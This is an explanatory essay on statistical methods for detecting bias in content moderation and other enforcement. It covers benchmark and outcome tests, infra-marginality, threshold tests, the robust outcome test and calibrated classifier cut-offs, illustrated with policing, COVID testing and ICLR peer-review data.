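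The data also don't show who removed a missing comment. It may have been YouTube's reviewers or software, the channel's owner, or the commenter. Jiang and colleagues simulated self-deletion by assuming that commenters had deleted up to half of the missing comments themselves, and the result for left and right held. However, they assumed the same rate of self-deletion everywhere, which shrinks both removal rates in proportion and so could hardly have changed the result. If commenters had instead deleted half of the missing comments on left-leaning videos but only a quarter of those on right-leaning ones, the matched rates of removal by others would be 1.26% and 1.89%, making the rate for right-leaning videos 50% higher. Nothing suggests that self-deletion was this uneven, but the data cannot rule it out.

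The data also miss anything removed before January 2018. PolitiFact had checked one of the videos in February 2016, so moderators had almost two years to remove comments from it before the first download. A filter that blocks comments immediately would leave no trace in these data. The study therefore tests only late removals, and a platform could be even-handed in those but biased in its automatic blocking, or the reverse.

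### Too few controls and too many

*Omitted-variable bias* arises when researchers leave out something relevant that the enforcer responds to and that differs between the groups. For instance, researchers who use word lists to identify threats will miss those made in polite language. If one group made more of these threats, even a fair enforcer would appear biased against that group.

The omitted difference may not run in the direction people expect. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) found toxic content in 21.4% of right-leaning election posts, 18.9% of left-leaning ones and only 4.0% of neutral ones. A test that doesn't measure toxicity would therefore be more likely to suggest bias against partisans in general than against one party. *F*** You Biden* also found Republican-leaning posts more toxic than Democratic-leaning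 ones, but it found more toxicity in the replies to Democratic-leaning posts, so studies of posts and studies of replies could need corrections in opposite directions.

Timing can be an omitted variable too. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) compared posts that disappeared from US news pages on Facebook with posts that stayed up, weighting each by user engagement. In an ordinary period, the two sets had a similar partisan mix. Around the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, removals fell disproportionately on right-leaning pages, but the posts that stayed up showed no such shift. The partisan mix alone cannot show whether Facebook became stricter with the right that week or right-leaning pages posted more that broke its rules.

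Controlling for every available variable can cause the opposite error, *included-variable bias*, in which a control hides the discrimination that the test is meant to detect. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) takes the term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres and illustrates it with a US Supreme Court case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company promoted only workers with a high school diploma, which excluded most of its Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. A statistician who compared only workers with the same education would have found no racial gap in promotions, because the diploma rule was the source of the gap.

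*Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues) presents a small model of the case. Workers without a diploma are never promoted, and the chance of promotion for the rest rises with experience from 0 to 100%. If 70% of white workers and 30% of Black workers have a diploma, and both groups are equally experienced, the company promotes 35% of white workers and 15% of Black workers. This gap of 20 percentage points remains after controlling for experience alone but disappears after also controlling for diplomas.

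Dislikes on YouTube could play the same role as the diploma. Jiang and colleagues controlled for them because a disliked video may attract people who flag comments, and right-leaning videos had more dislikes. But people also dislike videos because they disagree with them. If opponents of the right flag more comments, and YouTube removes what they flag without applying the same scrutiny elsewhere, conservatives lose comments because of who watches the videos. Matching right-leaning videos with equally disliked left-leaning ones would hide this. *Spiral of Silence* recommends flagging systems that distinguish offensive content from ideological disagreement, which dislikes don't do.

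The number of flags a comment gets depends on who reads it as well as what it says, even when politics plays no part. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, women were more likely than men to ask for the removal of the same comments (0.33 against 0.30), although they did not rate the comments as more toxic.

Jiang and colleagues' choice of word categories raises a similar problem. They kept the eight that best predicted removal in a preliminary analysis, which selects for what the enforcer responds to, whether or not it should. If a filter removed comments for mentioning Texas, which breaks no rule, and such comments were more common under right-leaning videos, controlling for American place names would hide the mistake by attributing the resulting gap in removals to content.

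It is harder to say whether the study should control for how extreme a channel is. Jiang and colleagues defend this control on the ground that extreme videos are more likely to call for violence or spread conspiracy theories. But the study is about comments, and commenting under a partisan video is not a violation. The researchers also found more extreme channels on the right than on the left. Someone who suspects YouTube of being too hard on strongly conservative channels would therefore say that this control hides part of the bias.

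### Adjusting only for risk

Jung and colleagues propose to use every available feature, but only for estimating how likely each case is to be a violation. Their method, *risk-adjusted regression*, has three steps. In moderation it would work as follows:

1. Reviewers label a sample of posts, and a statistical model learns from the labels to estimate each post's risk, meaning its probability of breaking the rule. The model may use any feature, including the author's group. A feature that says nothing about violations will have almost no effect on the estimate.
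2. The researchers compare removal rates between groups among posts with the same estimated risk, and control for nothing else.
3. They calculate how the answer would change if the enforcer had seen something relevant that was missing from the data.

For the second step, Jung and colleagues fit the equation

P(removed) = logit⁻¹(θ + g(risk))

Here g describes how removal rises with risk, and logit⁻¹ converts the sum into a probability. θ is zero for the comparison group, and a positive θ for the other group means higher odds of removal at the same risk.

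An invented example shows how much the choice of controls matters. Groups A and B each write 10,000 comments, of which 2,000 of A's and 1,000 of B's are abusive and the rest are mild. Reviewers find that 80% of abusive comments and 1% of mild ones break the rules, regardless of group or video. However, 80% of A's comments and 20% of B's are under widely disliked videos, where the enforcer is twice as likely to remove a comment than elsewhere.

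| Comments compared | A removed | B removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.2% | 4.7% | 2.6 |
| Abusive, disliked video | 60% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Abusive, other video | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Mild, disliked video | 2% | 2% | 1.0 |
| Mild, other video | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| **Abusive (80% risk)** | **54%** | **36%** | **1.5** |
| **Mild (1% risk)** | **1.8%** | **1.2%** | **1.5** |

The raw ratio of 2.6 is too high because A writes more abuse. Controlling for both wording and dislikes lowers it to 1.0, which makes the enforcer wrongly appear unbiased. Dislikes don't indicate whether a comment breaks the rules, so the model in step one leaves them out. Comparing comments of equal risk then gives a ratio of 1.5.

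In the third step, the researchers might worry about threats that only make sense in the context of the thread. Such threats could account for the whole gap in removals of abusive comments if they doubled a comment's chance of removal and appeared in 80% of A's abusive comments but 20% of B's. The researchers can then read some threads to judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Stopped minority pedestrians had about 1.7 times the odds of being frisked that stopped white pedestrians had. Controlling for everything the officers had recorded reduced this ratio to about 1.2, but adjusting only for the estimated risk that a person carried a weapon raised it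 to about 2. Officers often gave reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but did little to predict weapons, and the stopped white people were more likely to be armed than the stopped minority pedestrians. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

These results show that adding controls does not necessarily make an estimate more accurate. The fall from 79% to almost nothing on YouTube could mean that the controls captured real differences in rule-breaking, that some of them captured the bias, or both. To help settle this, reviewers could judge a sample of the comments from the first download against YouTube's rules without knowing a channel's politics. The researchers could then match on risk alone, though the result would depend on the accuracy of the reviewers' labels.

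A gap at equal risk also doesn't prove that the enforcer considers who the author is. Jung and colleagues simulated officers whose decisions ignored race. Minority pedestrians still had 1.6 to 1.7 times the odds of a frisk at equal risk, because the simulated officers relied on poor clues. The enforcer in the invented case likewise looks at dislikes and never at the group. Jung and colleagues count such a gap as unjustified even if nobody intended it.

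The method also treats all violations as equally important, but a platform may reasonably act sooner on a possible death threat than on an equally probable insult. Adding severity as a control can reintroduce included-variable bias. Opposite patterns can also cancel out in an average. In New York, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, while among high-risk people the order was reversed. A platform could similarly be too harsh on one party's mild posts and too lenient with its worst ones, and show no gap on average.

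### Moderators with opinions of their own

Studies of volunteer moderators have found gaps that remain after adjustment. Shen, Yoder and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, studied Big Issues Debate, a forum on Ravelry, a social network for people who knit, weave and spin. Its moderators usually crossed out the offending text instead of deleting it, and gave a reason, so the researchers could see what the moderators had acted on.

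The data covered 350,376 posts by 3,320 users over almost ten years. Readers could mark posts with "agree" or "disagree", and Shen and colleagues classed users as holding minority views if they drew more "disagree" than "agree" marks in most of their threads. On this forum, those users were generally conservatives. To control for behaviour, the researchers used a language model of the time to sort sentences into ten types, then measured how strongly each post showed the three types most common in moderated posts: personal opinions, emotional outbursts, and challenges to what others had said. They also controlled for how often moderators had acted against the user in the previous 30 days.

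With these controls, the odds of moderation were 5.7 times as high for posts by minority-view users. Shen and colleagues nevertheless call the effect small, because it had a Cohen's d of 0.13. Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The two figures seem to conflict, since the usual formula converts an odds ratio of 5.7 to a d of almost 1. The lower figure probably reflects the difference in the share of posts moderated, which is small because moderators act on few posts of any kind. For example, if they acted on 0.3% of majority-view posts, an odds ratio of 5.7 would mean they acted on about 1.7% of comparable minority-view posts. Most readers would not notice this difference, but someone who wrote 1,000 posts could expect 17 to be moderated instead of three, which does not seem negligible for that person.

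The gap may come from which posts users flagged rather than from the moderators' own judgement. Moderators reviewed flagged posts, and conservatives had more opponents on the forum to flag them. Shen and colleagues point out that even fair moderators would then miss more violations by the majority. This fits the complaints of sanctioned users, most of whom accepted that they had broken a rule but objected that similar posts by others had gone unpunished.

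The controls could make the bias look larger or smaller than it is. Rude posts probably attract "disagree" marks whatever their politics, so the measure of minority views may partly measure rudeness, which would exaggerate the bias. But the researchers identified risky behaviour from the moderators' own decisions. If moderators were too strict about the way conservatives tended to write, that style would count as risky, and controlling for it would hide some of the bias.

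Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, examined Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community. They estimated the political leanings of users and moderators from language and networks, using data on removed comments from 1.2 million users. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that opposed their politics. Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, reports that the study covered more than a hundred communities and that the bias was not limited to one side. According to Dataconomy (2024), the researchers analysed over 600 million comments. On a scale from 0 for a firm Republican to 100 for a firm Democrat, the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62. With this much data even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so significance is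 weak evidence of a large bias.

Unlike the YouTube study, this design can rule out a difference in the parties' violation rates as the only reason removals depend on whether the moderator and the commenter disagree. If one party's supporters simply broke the rules more often, moderators of both parties would remove more of their comments. But people may still behave worse among opponents. *F*** You Biden* found that people in both parties were slightly more toxic when replying to the other party than to their own.

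Experiments can rule that out, because the researchers decide what the comments contain. Ethical Psychology reprints the abstract of three studies in which supporters of a cause, such as gun rights or abortion rights, moderated what they believed were online forums. They were more likely to remove comments that opposed their cause, even courteous ones. Nautilus reports that participants whose identity was closely tied to the cause removed almost 30% of opposing comments and about 16% of supportive ones, while less committed participants removed about 20% of both. The participants were not working moderators, but people who volunteer to run a political forum may well be among the more committed.

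YouTube channel owners can also delete comments under their videos. If left-leaning owners deleted conservative comments and right-leaning owners deleted liberal ones at the same rate, left-leaning and right-leaning videos would lose equal shares of their comments. Jiang and colleagues' comparison would then show no gap, even though every owner was biased.

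## Can bias be read from how often the enforcer is right?

A benchmark test needs the right controls, and outsiders rarely know which ones to use. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed a test that works without controls. A bank may refuse minority applicants more often because it discriminates or because they are less likely to repay, so Becker suggested looking only at the loans the bank makes. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably accepted only unusually safe minority applicants.

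Becker's *outcome test* compares how often decisions about each group turn out to be right. In policing and moderation, where the decision harms the person, a low success rate for a group is a sign of discrimination against it, whereas in lending the sign is a high success rate. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers have probably been searching its members on weaker evidence. For an enforcer that removes posts, the success rate is its precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rules.

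The test seems to avoid the base-rate problem. If group A breaks a rule twice as often as group B, an even-handed enforcer will remove more of A's posts, but by Becker's reasoning, removals from the two groups should be equally likely to be justified. The test doesn't require knowing how many violations stayed up. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS relied on a similar comparison.

In world two, the enforcer was right in 475 of its 890 removals from A (53.4%) and 400 of its 495 removals from B (80.8%). The outcome test correctly suggests bias against A. In world one, the figures are 89.9% for A and 80.8% for B, so the test suggests bias against B, even though that enforcer had the same error rates for both groups.

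### Why the average misleads

To see what goes wrong in world one, suppose the enforcer removes two types of post. Blatant posts always break the rule, and borderline posts break it half the time. A publishes 710 blatant and 180 borderline posts, and B publishes 305 and 190. The enforcer removes all of these and leaves up every post less likely to break the rule. It removes 800 violations and 90 permitted posts from A, and 400 violations and 95 permitted posts from B, which are the totals in world one. Both groups face the same standard, and A's precision is higher only because 80% of its removed posts are blatant, compared with 62% of B's.

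A double standard would show up in the least risky posts that the enforcer still removes, which economists call the marginal cases. Here, these borderline posts violate equally often in both groups. Precision averages over all removed posts, including blatant ones that any enforcer would remove, a flaw in outcome tests called *infra-marginality*.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example from policing. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell which drivers have the higher chance. If officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, they find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers. Under the outcome test, the lower rate for Black drivers would suggest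 discrimination against them, even though officers applied the same threshold to everyone. The rates would be the same even if officers favoured Black drivers by searching them only at 45% or above, while searching white drivers at 5% or above.

Infra-marginality can also hide bias. Suppose the enforcer in world one also removes 159 of A's posts that have a 30% chance of violating, but leaves up B's posts with the same risk. A's precision falls to 80.8%, the same as B's, so the outcome test does not detect the double standard.

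The economists Knowles, Persico and Todd defended the outcome test in 2001 with a model in which people respond to enforcement. Drivers who expect more searches carry less contraband, and officers shift their searches to the drivers most likely to carry it, until the average search succeeds as often as the marginal one. As Simoiu and colleagues note, critics have objected that the model requires every driver to know exactly how likely officers are to search him. Platform users know even less about what triggers its filter.

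### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu and colleagues proposed estimating the thresholds directly. Their *threshold test* assumes that each stopped driver has some probability of carrying contraband, given everything the officer can see. The spread of these probabilities within a group is the group's *risk distribution*. The search rate is the share of the distribution above the officers' threshold, and the success rate, or hit rate, is the average probability within that share. Researchers can observe both rates but not the distribution or the threshold.

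The two rates do not determine the threshold, even when they seem to clearly support one conclusion. To show this, Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations, each with a red and a blue group of drivers. The averages and spreads in the table follow from the curves they chose.

| | First situation, red | First situation, blue | Second situation, red | Second situation, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
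| Search rate | 71% | 64% | 71% | 64% |
| Hit rate | 39% | 44% | 39% | 44% |
| **Threshold for a search** | **30%** | **35%** | **30%** | **25%** |
| Average risk | 35% | 39% | 35% | 34% |
| Spread of risk (standard deviation) | 9 points | 9 points | 9 points | 18 points |

In both situations officers search red drivers more often and find contraband on them less often, so the benchmark and outcome tests both suggest discrimination against red drivers. That is correct in the first situation but wrong in the second, where blue drivers face the lower search threshold. Blue drivers' risk varies far more in the second situation, so officers can easily recognize the low-risk ones and leave them alone, and those they do search tend to be high-risk.

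Simoiu and colleagues argue that the second situation is quite ordinary. For example, innocent members of a minority who expect discrimination may act as nervously as guilty people, which makes the two harder to tell apart. In moderation, irony or slang that reviewers don't understand could have the same effect.

The threshold test therefore has to add assumptions. Its model of a traffic stop has three steps:

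1. The driver's risk comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its average and its spread depend on the driver's race and the police department.
2. The officer searches if the risk reaches the threshold that the department applies to that race.
3. The search finds contraband with a probability equal to the driver's risk.

With four racial groups and 100 departments, this gives 400 combinations. Each has three unknowns (average, spread and threshold) but only two observed rates, so there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. To reduce the number of unknowns, the model assumes that

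average risk = logit⁻¹(race effect + department effect)

with a similar rule for the spread. Differences between races then follow the same pattern in every department. This leaves 606 unknowns, which the researchers estimated by Bayesian methods, starting from loose assumptions about plausible values and updating them with the data.

They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

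| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

For Black and Hispanic drivers, all three tests suggest discrimination. For Asian drivers, the outcome test also suggests it, but officers searched them least often, and their estimated threshold is close to that of white drivers. The two simpler tests gave opposite results for Black and white drivers in 42 departments. In 57 others, both suggested discrimination against Black drivers, and in one, both suggested discrimination against white drivers. The estimated thresholds were lower for Black than for white drivers in nearly every department.

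Raleigh is one of the places where the simpler tests disagree. Officers there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimates search thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. By its estimates, more of the Black drivers were at very high risk of carrying contraband, much as A had more blatant posts in world one. Some independent evidence supports this. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search prompted by the officer seeing suspected contraband, and across the state such searches found contraband 52% of the time.

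These thresholds depend on the model used to estimate them. The model closely reproduced the departments' search and hit rates, but very different thresholds can fit the same rates, as in the example of the red and blue drivers. Other checks are more informative. When Simoiu and colleagues counted only searches that required stronger evidence, the estimated thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers, and the gaps remained. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the test found almost no difference between days, as it should. They could not check whether officers suspected more serious contraband in some groups, which might justify a search at a lower probability.

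Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, replaced the beta curves with another family of curves. On 2.7 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, the new thresholds correlated at 0.95 with those from the original model, and both versions indicated discrimination against Black and Hispanic people. The choice of curve therefore mattered little in this dataset, though the two versions share the other assumptions.

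The threshold test has also been useful outside policing, including in the study of COVID-19 testing. In 2020, Black Americans tested positive more often than white Americans, which suggested that Black people had to be more likely to be ill to get a test. Pierson (2020), in *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests*, pointed out that this comparison was an outcome test. Because infection was more common among Black Americans, their tests might have been positive more often even if everyone had faced the same threshold. In Indiana counties, however, the estimated thresholds were generally higher for Black and Hispanic residents, so infra-marginality did not fully account for the gap. Many records lacked the patient's race or ethnicity, but the result held under three ways of handling the data.

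A study of moderation could use Reddit's communities in place of police departments, but the assumption that group differences follow the same pattern everywhere would be harder to defend. If people behave worse among political opponents, as *F\*\*\* You Biden* found on X, conservatives might break the rules more often in left-leaning communities and liberals in right-leaning ones.

### Requiring two tests to agree

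The *robust outcome test* in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) uses only decision rates and success rates, without estimating the risk distributions. It indicates discrimination only when the benchmark and outcome tests point to the same group. In moderation, it indicates bias against a group only if the enforcer removes that group's posts more often and those removals are justified less often.

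| | World one | World two |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement rate, A / B | 8.9% / 4.95% | 8.9% / 4.95% |
| Precision, A / B | 89.9% / 80.8% | 53.4% / 80.8% |
| Benchmark test suggests bias against | A | A |
| Outcome test suggests bias against | B | A |
| **Robust outcome test** | **inconclusive** | **bias against A** |

An auditor who saw only world one's counts could not tell whether the enforcer was biased. The counts fit the even-handed enforcer that removed every blatant and borderline post, but they also fit a biased one that removed 740 blatant posts from A, plus 150 of A's posts that had a 40% chance of violating, and left up B's posts with the same chance.

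In world two, the conclusion rests on a theorem. Let t_A and t_B be the probabilities of violation at which the enforcer starts to remove posts from each group. Gaebler and Goel proved that, under one condition, if

P(removed | A) > P(removed | B)

and

P(violates | removed, A) < P(violates | removed, B)

then t_A < t_B, meaning that the enforcer removes A's posts on weaker evidence. The benchmark comparison here uses the raw enforcement rates, without controls, so nobody can distort the result by choosing the wrong ones.

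The condition is the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. It requires that, as the probability of violating rises, A's share of the posts with that probability either never falls or never rises.

Gaebler and Goel, in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove the theorem by supposing the opposite and showing that one of the two warning signs must then be missing. For moderation, the argument runs as follows:

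1. Suppose the enforcer is no stricter with A, so that A's threshold is at least as high as B's.
2. If A breaks the rule less often than B, the condition implies that no larger a share of A's posts than of B's lies above any given threshold. At equal thresholds, the enforcer would remove A's posts no more often than B's, and raising A's threshold can only reduce A's removals. The first inequality is therefore false.
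3. If A breaks the rule more often, the condition implies that A's posts above any given threshold violate at least as often as B's. Raising A's threshold can only make A's removals more precise. The second inequality is therefore false.
4. If both inequalities are true, the supposition in step 1 must be wrong, and A's threshold is lower.

The auditor does not need to know which group breaks the rule more often, because the proof covers both cases. A more general version of the theorem also covers enforcers that become gradually more likely to act as the risk rises, instead of acting at a sharp threshold, provided they respond to risk in a similar way for both groups.

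### When the condition fails

The second situation with the red and blue drivers breaks the condition. Two parameters, α and β, set the shape of a beta curve. Gaebler and Goel show that two such curves meet the condition only if one group has an α at least as large and a β at least as small as the other's. In the first situation, α and β are 10.2 and 18.8 for red drivers and 10.3 and 16.2 for blue drivers, so the condition holds. In the second, they are 10.8 and 19.8 for red drivers and 2.1 and 4.1 for blue drivers. Both are larger for red drivers, so the condition fails. The red share of drivers rises until risk reaches about 36%, then falls. The robust test would wrongly indicate that officers discriminated against red drivers.

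The same thing could happen in moderation. An enforcer with a single standard would produce world two's counts if A published 60 blatant posts and 830 borderline ones, while B still published 305 and 190. A's share would then rise from 49% of the posts that stay up to 81% of the borderline posts, and fall to 16% of the blatant ones. A platform with world two's counts could therefore reply that A's posts are harder to judge, for instance because A's members joke in words that B's members use only as insults.

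An auditor shouldn't accept that reply without evidence. Posts can be hard to judge because they are ambiguous or because the enforcer ignores information that would settle the question. Gaebler and Goel make a similar point about redlining, in which American lenders could justify refusing loans to minorities by ignoring evidence that individual applicants were creditworthy. A filter that reacts mainly to particular words, as AutoMod appeared to do, may misjudge posts that would be easy for a person reading the whole sentence.

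Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on real data from four fields: loan defaults, rearrests among defendants with COMPAS scores, weapons found on pedestrians in New York, and law students' success in the bar exam. They estimated each person's risk and found that the groups' shares generally rose or fell steadily as risk increased, though not perfectly. The estimates were rough because the researchers did not have all the information that the original decision-makers had.

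They then used these real risk distributions to simulate decisions with many pairs of thresholds for Black and white people. When the thresholds were equal, the robust test was almost always inconclusive, as it should be. When the thresholds differed and the test gave an answer, the answer was nearly always right. The ordinary outcome test often suggested discrimination against the group the simulated decision-makers favoured.

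In exchange for this reliability, the robust test misses a lot of real discrimination, especially when base rates differ widely. A group that breaks the rule much more often will usually have both more removals and a larger share of correct ones, even if the enforcer is somewhat harsher with it. The robust test would also miss the bias of the enforcer that removed 159 extra posts from A at 30% risk. This is a serious weakness in disputes about political moderation, where one side's main defence is often that the other breaks the rules far more.

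### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel applied the robust test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. In 33 agencies, officers searched Black people more often than white people and found contraband on them less often. The same was true of Hispanic people in 32 agencies. Nearly all the other comparisons were inconclusive.

The ordinary outcome test would have suggested discrimination against white people, compared with Black people, in about a third of the agencies. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible given earlier research, but a test is not much use if people trust it only when it confirms what they expect. A better reason for doubt is that officers in nearly all of those agencies searched Black people more often than white people, so the two simpler tests gave opposite results.

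The researchers could not check the condition in the California data, because officers recorded many details only when they made a search. The evidence for it comes from the New York stops, which are similar but not the same. The results also cover only the decision to search people the police had already stopped. Discrimination in choosing whom to stop can change the risk distributions at the search stage, and it probably explains why the white pedestrians stopped in New York were more often armed.

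Moderation has a similar first stage, which is choosing which posts to review. If fair reviewers see all of A's posts but only a random half of B's, B's removals fall by half while their precision stays the same. When both groups break the rule equally often, the outcome test therefore shows no gap and the robust test is inconclusive, even though the enforcer is twice as likely to remove a violation by A as one by B.

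### A null result in peer review

In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) adapted the robust test to peer review, which is closer to moderation because people judge texts. They studied ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where reviewers score each paper and a senior reviewer, called an area chair, decides the unclear cases. Among 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025, chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution less often than other papers with the same scores, by between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points in the two halves of the data.

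If chairs held those papers to a higher standard, the ones they accepted should later have been cited more than comparable papers from prestigious institutions, but they were cited less. Citations partly reflect fame, so this does not prove that the chairs judged quality correctly, but the robust test found no discrimination.

For authors outside Western, rich and democratic countries, the two tests disagreed in the opposite direction. These authors' accepted papers drew more citations, so the outcome test alone would have suggested that chairs held them to a higher standard. But chairs had accepted their papers slightly more often than other papers with the same scores, so the robust test again found no evidence of bias.

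ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but authors may post their papers online before the decision. The prestige gap was 3.4 points among papers posted before the decision and 0.2 points among the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chairs may have used an institution's reputation as evidence of quality. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*. Outcome tests may not detect it, because a decision-maker who uses accurate information about groups can still apply the same threshold to everyone.

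Suppose the same ambiguous sentence breaks the rule 60% of the time when a member of A writes it and 40% of the time when a member of B does. An enforcer that uses these rates and removes posts that are at least 50% likely to break the rule will remove the sentence only when it comes from A. It applies the same threshold to both groups, so it does not discriminate in the sense Becker's test is meant to measure. But a member of A who wrote the sentence innocently loses a post that would have stayed up if a member of B had written it, and many people would call that bias. An auditor could detect it by submitting the same text under different names.

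### Could these tests work on moderation data?

Researchers built these tests for policing and lending, and uses on moderation data are hard to find. Two studies of online platforms come close. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), which is about LinkedIn, uses a hiring example to explain infra-marginality. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022) examined the false positives of a Twitter model that scored tweets for mild abuse, but Twitter did not use that model to decide which tweets to remove.

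The lack of such studies probably has more to do with access than with the method, since outsiders usually cannot read removed posts and the platform would have to supply them. For each group, a robust outcome test requires the number of posts, the number of removals, and the share of removals that were justified. It doesn't require labels for the millions of posts that stayed up, so it takes much less work than measuring detection rates. In world two, reviewers who judged a random 100 removals from each group would expect to find about 53 justified for A and 81 for B, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

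The harder problem is deciding which removals were justified. Whether a post broke a rule against hate speech is a judgement, unlike whether a police search of a car found contraband. If labellers in world two shared the enforcer's bias and approved all of A's removals, A's precision would rise from 53.4% to 100%, and the outcome test would suggest bias against B.

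## What can a platform measure when it can see the scores?

Outsiders have to infer an enforcer's threshold from what it removed. A platform that uses a classifier chose the cut-off itself and can look up the score of every post, including the posts it left up. But using one cut-off holds every group to the same standard only if the scores are calibrated, so that posts with the same score are equally likely to break the rules whichever group they come from.

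The same COMPAS score corresponded to a higher risk of reoffending for men than for women. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that in Broward County, women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, and men with that score more than 60% of the time. A judge who jailed everyone with a score of seven or more would therefore have jailed women who posed less risk than some of the men he released. Yet the scores were well calibrated by race. At a score of seven, police rearrested 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants, according to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017). A platform that finds its scores calibrated for one pair of groups can't assume that they are calibrated for another.

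### Where should the threshold be?

The Facebook team, Bakalar and colleagues, starts from the harm that errors do. Let a wrongful removal cost 1 and a missed violation cost c. If a post has a probability p of breaking the rule, removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p, and leaving it up has an expected cost of c × p. Removal is the better choice when

1 − p < c × p

which rearranges to

p > 1 / (1 + c)

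A platform that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation has c = 1/4, so it should remove posts that are more than 80% likely to violate. In the team's spam example, a wrongful removal is ten times as bad, and the threshold is 91%.

The group's violation rate does not appear in the formula. To see why, suppose the platform raises its threshold slightly, so that it now leaves up n posts which each have a probability p of violating. It avoids n × (1 − p) wrongful removals and misses n × p more violations. At the best threshold the saving equals the added cost, so

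n × (1 − p) = c × n × p

and n cancels out. A group that breaks the rule more often will usually have more posts above the threshold, but that is no reason to move the threshold.

Bakalar and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who must decide which patients to treat for cancer. Untreated cancer is four times as harmful as needless chemotherapy, so the doctor treats anyone whose risk is above 20%. In the example, 26% of the women and 22% of the men have cancer, and more of the men's cases are in the low-risk categories. With this rule, the doctor misses 22% of the women's cancers and 43% of the men's. To equalize those rates, the doctor would have to treat some men who are better off without treatment, or leave some women who need it untreated. This argument is also the team's main answer in the dispute over false positive rates.

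The cancer example is easier than moderation because both kinds of error harm the patient. In moderation, a wrongful removal mainly harms the post's author and a missed violation mainly harms readers, so authors would want a very high threshold and readers a lower one. Someone has to choose between these preferences before the formula can convert that choice into a number.

### The implied threshold

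The *implied threshold* is the share of posts scored right at the enforcement cut-off that actually break the rules. If the scores are calibrated, it equals the cut-off. If they aren't, a single cut-off of 0.8 can have an implied threshold of 70% for one group and 80% for another.

An auditor can also use c = (1 − p) / p to calculate the relative costs that would justify the implied threshold. At 70%, c is 0.43, so the platform accepts one wrongful removal to prevent about 2.3 violations. At 80%, it accepts one to prevent four violations. The platform has a double standard unless it meant to treat the first group's violations as more harmful, or wrongful removals of that group's posts as less harmful.

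Few posts score exactly 0.8, so a platform could estimate the implied threshold by averaging over posts with nearby scores. Violations are rare, so low scores are much more common than high ones, and most posts near the cut-off are slightly below it. This makes the average too low, by an amount that can differ between groups.

Suppose a platform has labels for 600 posts from each group with scores between 0.65 and 0.95. For simplicity, the table rounds the scores.

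| Score | A's posts | A's violations | B's posts | B's violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 420 | 273 (65%) |
| **0.8 (cut-off)** | **200** | **140 (70%)** | **140** | **112 (80%)** |
| 0.9 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| All | 600 | 420 (70%) | 600 | 423 (70.5%) |

At the cut-off, the platform removes A's posts when they are 70% likely to violate and B's only when they are 80% likely. The averages for the whole window are almost identical because most of B's posts in it have low scores, so comparing averages makes the enforcer appear even-handed.

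Bakalar and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting a line to the posts around the cut-off:

1. They choose a window that extends the same distance on either side of the cut-off, here 0.15.
2. They give each post a weight of [1 − (distance from cut-off / 0.15)³]³. A post at the cut-off has a weight of 1, a post 0.1 away has a weight of 0.35, and a post at the edge has none.
3. They fit a weighted linear regression that predicts whether a post violates from how far its score is from the cut-off.
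4. They read off the height of the line at the cut-off, which they call the *prevalence at the threshold*.

For the invented data, this gives 70% for A and 80% for B. With 600 labels per group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

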